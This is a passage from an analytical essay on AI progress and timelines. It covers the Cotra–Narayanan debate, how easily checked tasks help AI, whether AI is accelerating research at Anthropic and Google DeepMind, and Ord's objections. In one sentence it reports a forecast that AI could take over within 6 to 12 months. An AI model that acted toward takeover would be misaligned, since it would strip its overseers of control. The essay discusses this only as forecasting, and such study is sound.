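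They also disagreed about where the effects would appear first. Cotra worried that companies would put little effort into products and use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so the public would see few warning signs. Narayanan thought companies had already put more work into products than they wanted to. He expected the effects outside the companies to spread gradually over decades, whatever happened inside them.

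### What would have changed their minds

Narayanan agreed that several observations would count against his view.

| Observation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general assistant, by 2026, that can send emails and book flights well enough for Narayanan to want it | Unclear |
| An agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is slow and expensive | No clear case; in August, Cotra judged a 100-guest wedding far out of reach |
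| A real-world skill, such as driving, that AI learns almost entirely in a laboratory | No clear case; driverless cars also learned on public roads |
| AI companies giving AI broad responsibilities, including control of large sums of money | Partly met; AI leads a growing share of Anthropic's research |

Cotra was less explicit about what would change her own mind. She described a spectrum from inventing one brilliant algorithm to collecting billions of examples for each job, and hoped that AI development would fall near the second end. Evidence that every occupation needs its own huge dataset would therefore count against her view, as would evidence from inside AI companies that they rely little on AI.

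METR's staff have since had such a look at Anthropic, and their findings support Cotra's view of where the effects appear first. Narayanan had said that seeing AI companies defer to AI so broadly would "substantially change" his views on much of the debate. But the evidence so far is mostly about research and coding, and it doesn't show how quickly other organisations will follow.

### The advantage of a checkable answer

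In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much it helps AI to be able to check its work. He looked at software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, such as building a replacement for an existing program. AI's time horizon on these tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's.

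Applying Greenblatt's factors to METR's February figure of 12 hours gives 240 hours (six weeks of work) for easily checked tasks and four to six hours for typical tasks inside a company. The estimate for company tasks is very uncertain, because Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work implied a 33-fold gap.

AI benefits in two ways when answers can be checked. During training, the developer can reward correct answers automatically. During the task, the AI can write tests, run them and fix whatever fails, so a poor decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt's results suggest that the second advantage is larger. AI does much worse when the developer can easily check the answer but the AI can't, and only a little worse than that when nobody can.

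He also tested AI on some very large tasks. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, it made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at choosing what to investigate. The research task was also easy to check, so being easy to check doesn't ensure that AI will do well on work that needs good ideas.

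Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, and that good judgment in one area doesn't yet carry over well to others. This is evidence against the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind, though it comes mainly from one researcher's experience.

Other evidence suggests that AI's judgment is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research, but it is easier than deciding which project to start.

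Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People may simply want to choose their own goals, so this doesn't prove that Claude would have planned badly.

### Open-ended and physical work

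AI's results are much weaker on open-ended work than on software. In April, AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower failure rate for AI agents, about one in three attempts. The two figures come from different tasks, and neither measures professional work in general. Both are at least eight months old, which is a long time at the current pace of progress.

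According to the same Stanford report, robots struggle in unstructured environments, with driverless cars a notable exception. Companies now operate them on a mass scale, and the cars' early safety record is promising. Each side can use this example, because it shows that machines can master a difficult physical task in a messy environment, but only after years of testing on real roads.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests that disagreement about the physical world now explains much of the dispute over AI risk. Many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would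 then make in each calendar year. If the answer is one or two, factories and laboratories are limiting progress, as Narayanan's view would suggest. If it is ten, AI may soon be able to do physical work as well.

Cotra and Greenblatt both expect physical work to take somewhat longer than research. They forecast when AI will reach a milestone called parity. AI reaches parity in a field when losing all the people would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. In spring 2026, Cotra's median dates were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in producing everything that AI depends on. Greenblatt's medians were early 2031 and late 2034, although his second milestone also includes the ability to win wars. He warns that the gap between two medians overstates the typical wait between the events.

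### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, it might overcome these weaknesses sooner than past progress suggests. Reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind give very different impressions of whether this is happening.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that could help the public track AI development. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

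Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

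A month later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to give a different answer. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Anthropic's figure is a share of the *work*, while Google's index measures the *results*. Even a large share of the work can produce a modest speed-up. If AI does a share s of the old workload instantly and doesn't help with the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

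1 / (1 − s)

For Anthropic's 26%, the speed-up is about a factor of 1.35. If the 12% of Google's code changes that needed no human help represented 12% of all its research work, the factor would be 1.14. Google could easily miss such a small change in an index that varies from model to model. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI is mostly doing extra work that nobody would have done before.

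Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something broader than the October report did. AI can help scientists design, train and debug new models without making the company's index rise faster. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, but frequent releases can also mean that each model improves less. An executive's judgment in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though he knows about work done after the report.

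METR compared Anthropic's recent models with the company's earlier ones and found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. When METR included models from other developers, the speedup fell to a factor of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

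The conclusion also depends on which of Anthropic's models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models can argue for one sudden jump with no lasting acceleration. That explanation doesn't fit once the unreleased models are added.

Even the wording of a result can change the impression it gives. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest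 sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### Whether a speed-up brings AGI closer

METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to the abilities that AI lacks. If AI, at the old pace, needed four more years to master all checkable work and ten to master work that depends on judgment, AGI would be ten years away, because it requires both. Doubling the speed of progress on checkable work alone would shorten the four years to two but leave AGI ten years away. Doubling the speed of progress on both would bring AGI within five years.

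Forecasters who expect the speed-up to apply broadly and keep growing get very early dates. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for AI-led work and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

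Todd's dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% as early as February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate than the first 26%.

### Ord's objections

Toby Ord described 14 common mistakes about AI timelines in his July interview. One is to assume that the current test is the last one. AI often goes from poor to nearly perfect scores on a test, and people then notice an important ability that the test didn't measure. It is unclear whether AI has one more such ability to master or ten.

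Ord gives the example of mathematicians, who once spent about half their time on numerical calculations. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over much of their algebra, but mathematicians still had plenty to do. If AI takes over proofs, they may spend more time choosing questions and inventing new theories. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September is consistent with this, since people had posed the question long before. But Ord's objection would sound just as reasonable when AI had only one ability left to gain, so it supports wide uncertainty more than a late date.

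He also objects to treating AI research as only programming or a long series of small improvements. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, and sometimes need an entirely new idea. Greenblatt's trials support this objection. But METR's later finding suggests that AI can speed up overall progress a good deal before it masters those skills.

Ord uses the example of a café to explain why success in mathematics may not carry over easily to other work. AI became good at mathematics partly by trial and error. To learn to run a profitable café in the same way, it might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Simulated cafés would help only if they were realistic enough, and Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether simulations would be.

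Finally, Ord distinguishes intelligence from the ability to do a senior job. He compares a superintelligent AI fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but isn't ready to run Apple. He guesses that gaining the experience and trust could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies of an AI could share what they learn, but they couldn't learn from events, such as a recession, until those events happened.

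This delay affects some milestones more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay AGI. Automating AI research requires experience in only one industry, where companies can give AI as much practice as they can afford. Ord himself doesn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, although he thinks it unlikely.

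### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most direct test of transfer would be to leave whole occupations out of an AI's training. A developer could train a model on code, mathematics and simulations, but nothing about insurance claims or event planning. Researchers would then count how many real examples the model needed to do those jobs as well as a competent person. If the number fell from millions to thousands between one generation of models and the next, Cotra would be right about transfer. If it hardly fell, companies would have to teach AI one occupation at a time. Outsiders can't run this test now because, as Cotra noted, they don't know what companies train their models on.

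Reliability needs a separate test, and Narayanan's group has been working on ways to measure it. Researchers could give an agent the same hundred errands many times, with as much computing power as it needed, and count serious mistakes separately from failures to finish. High reliability would be strong evidence against a speed limit even if each errand were very expensive, because Narayanan doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.

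Companies could measure AI's effect on research by seeing how output changes without either the AI or the people. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines its milestones by how much output would fall without people. The first, "adequacy", comes when AI can make any progress at all on its own. No company will fire its researchers to test this, but it could randomly assign similar projects to people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. Each group would need the same number of chips, and the projects would have to last months and include choosing what to study.

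Anthropic and Google DeepMind could also publish the same figures, including their progress on a shared index that covers unreleased models, and the computing power behind that progress. If both companies progressed faster than computing power could explain, Google's steady trend in October would look like a delay in the same speed-up. If only Anthropic did, the speed-up might depend on how Anthropic works or tests its models.

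For physical work, researchers could track Cotra's measure of how many years of progress at the old pace a field makes in each calendar year. Analysts already follow battery prices closely, so they would notice if prices fell as much in one year as they used to in five.
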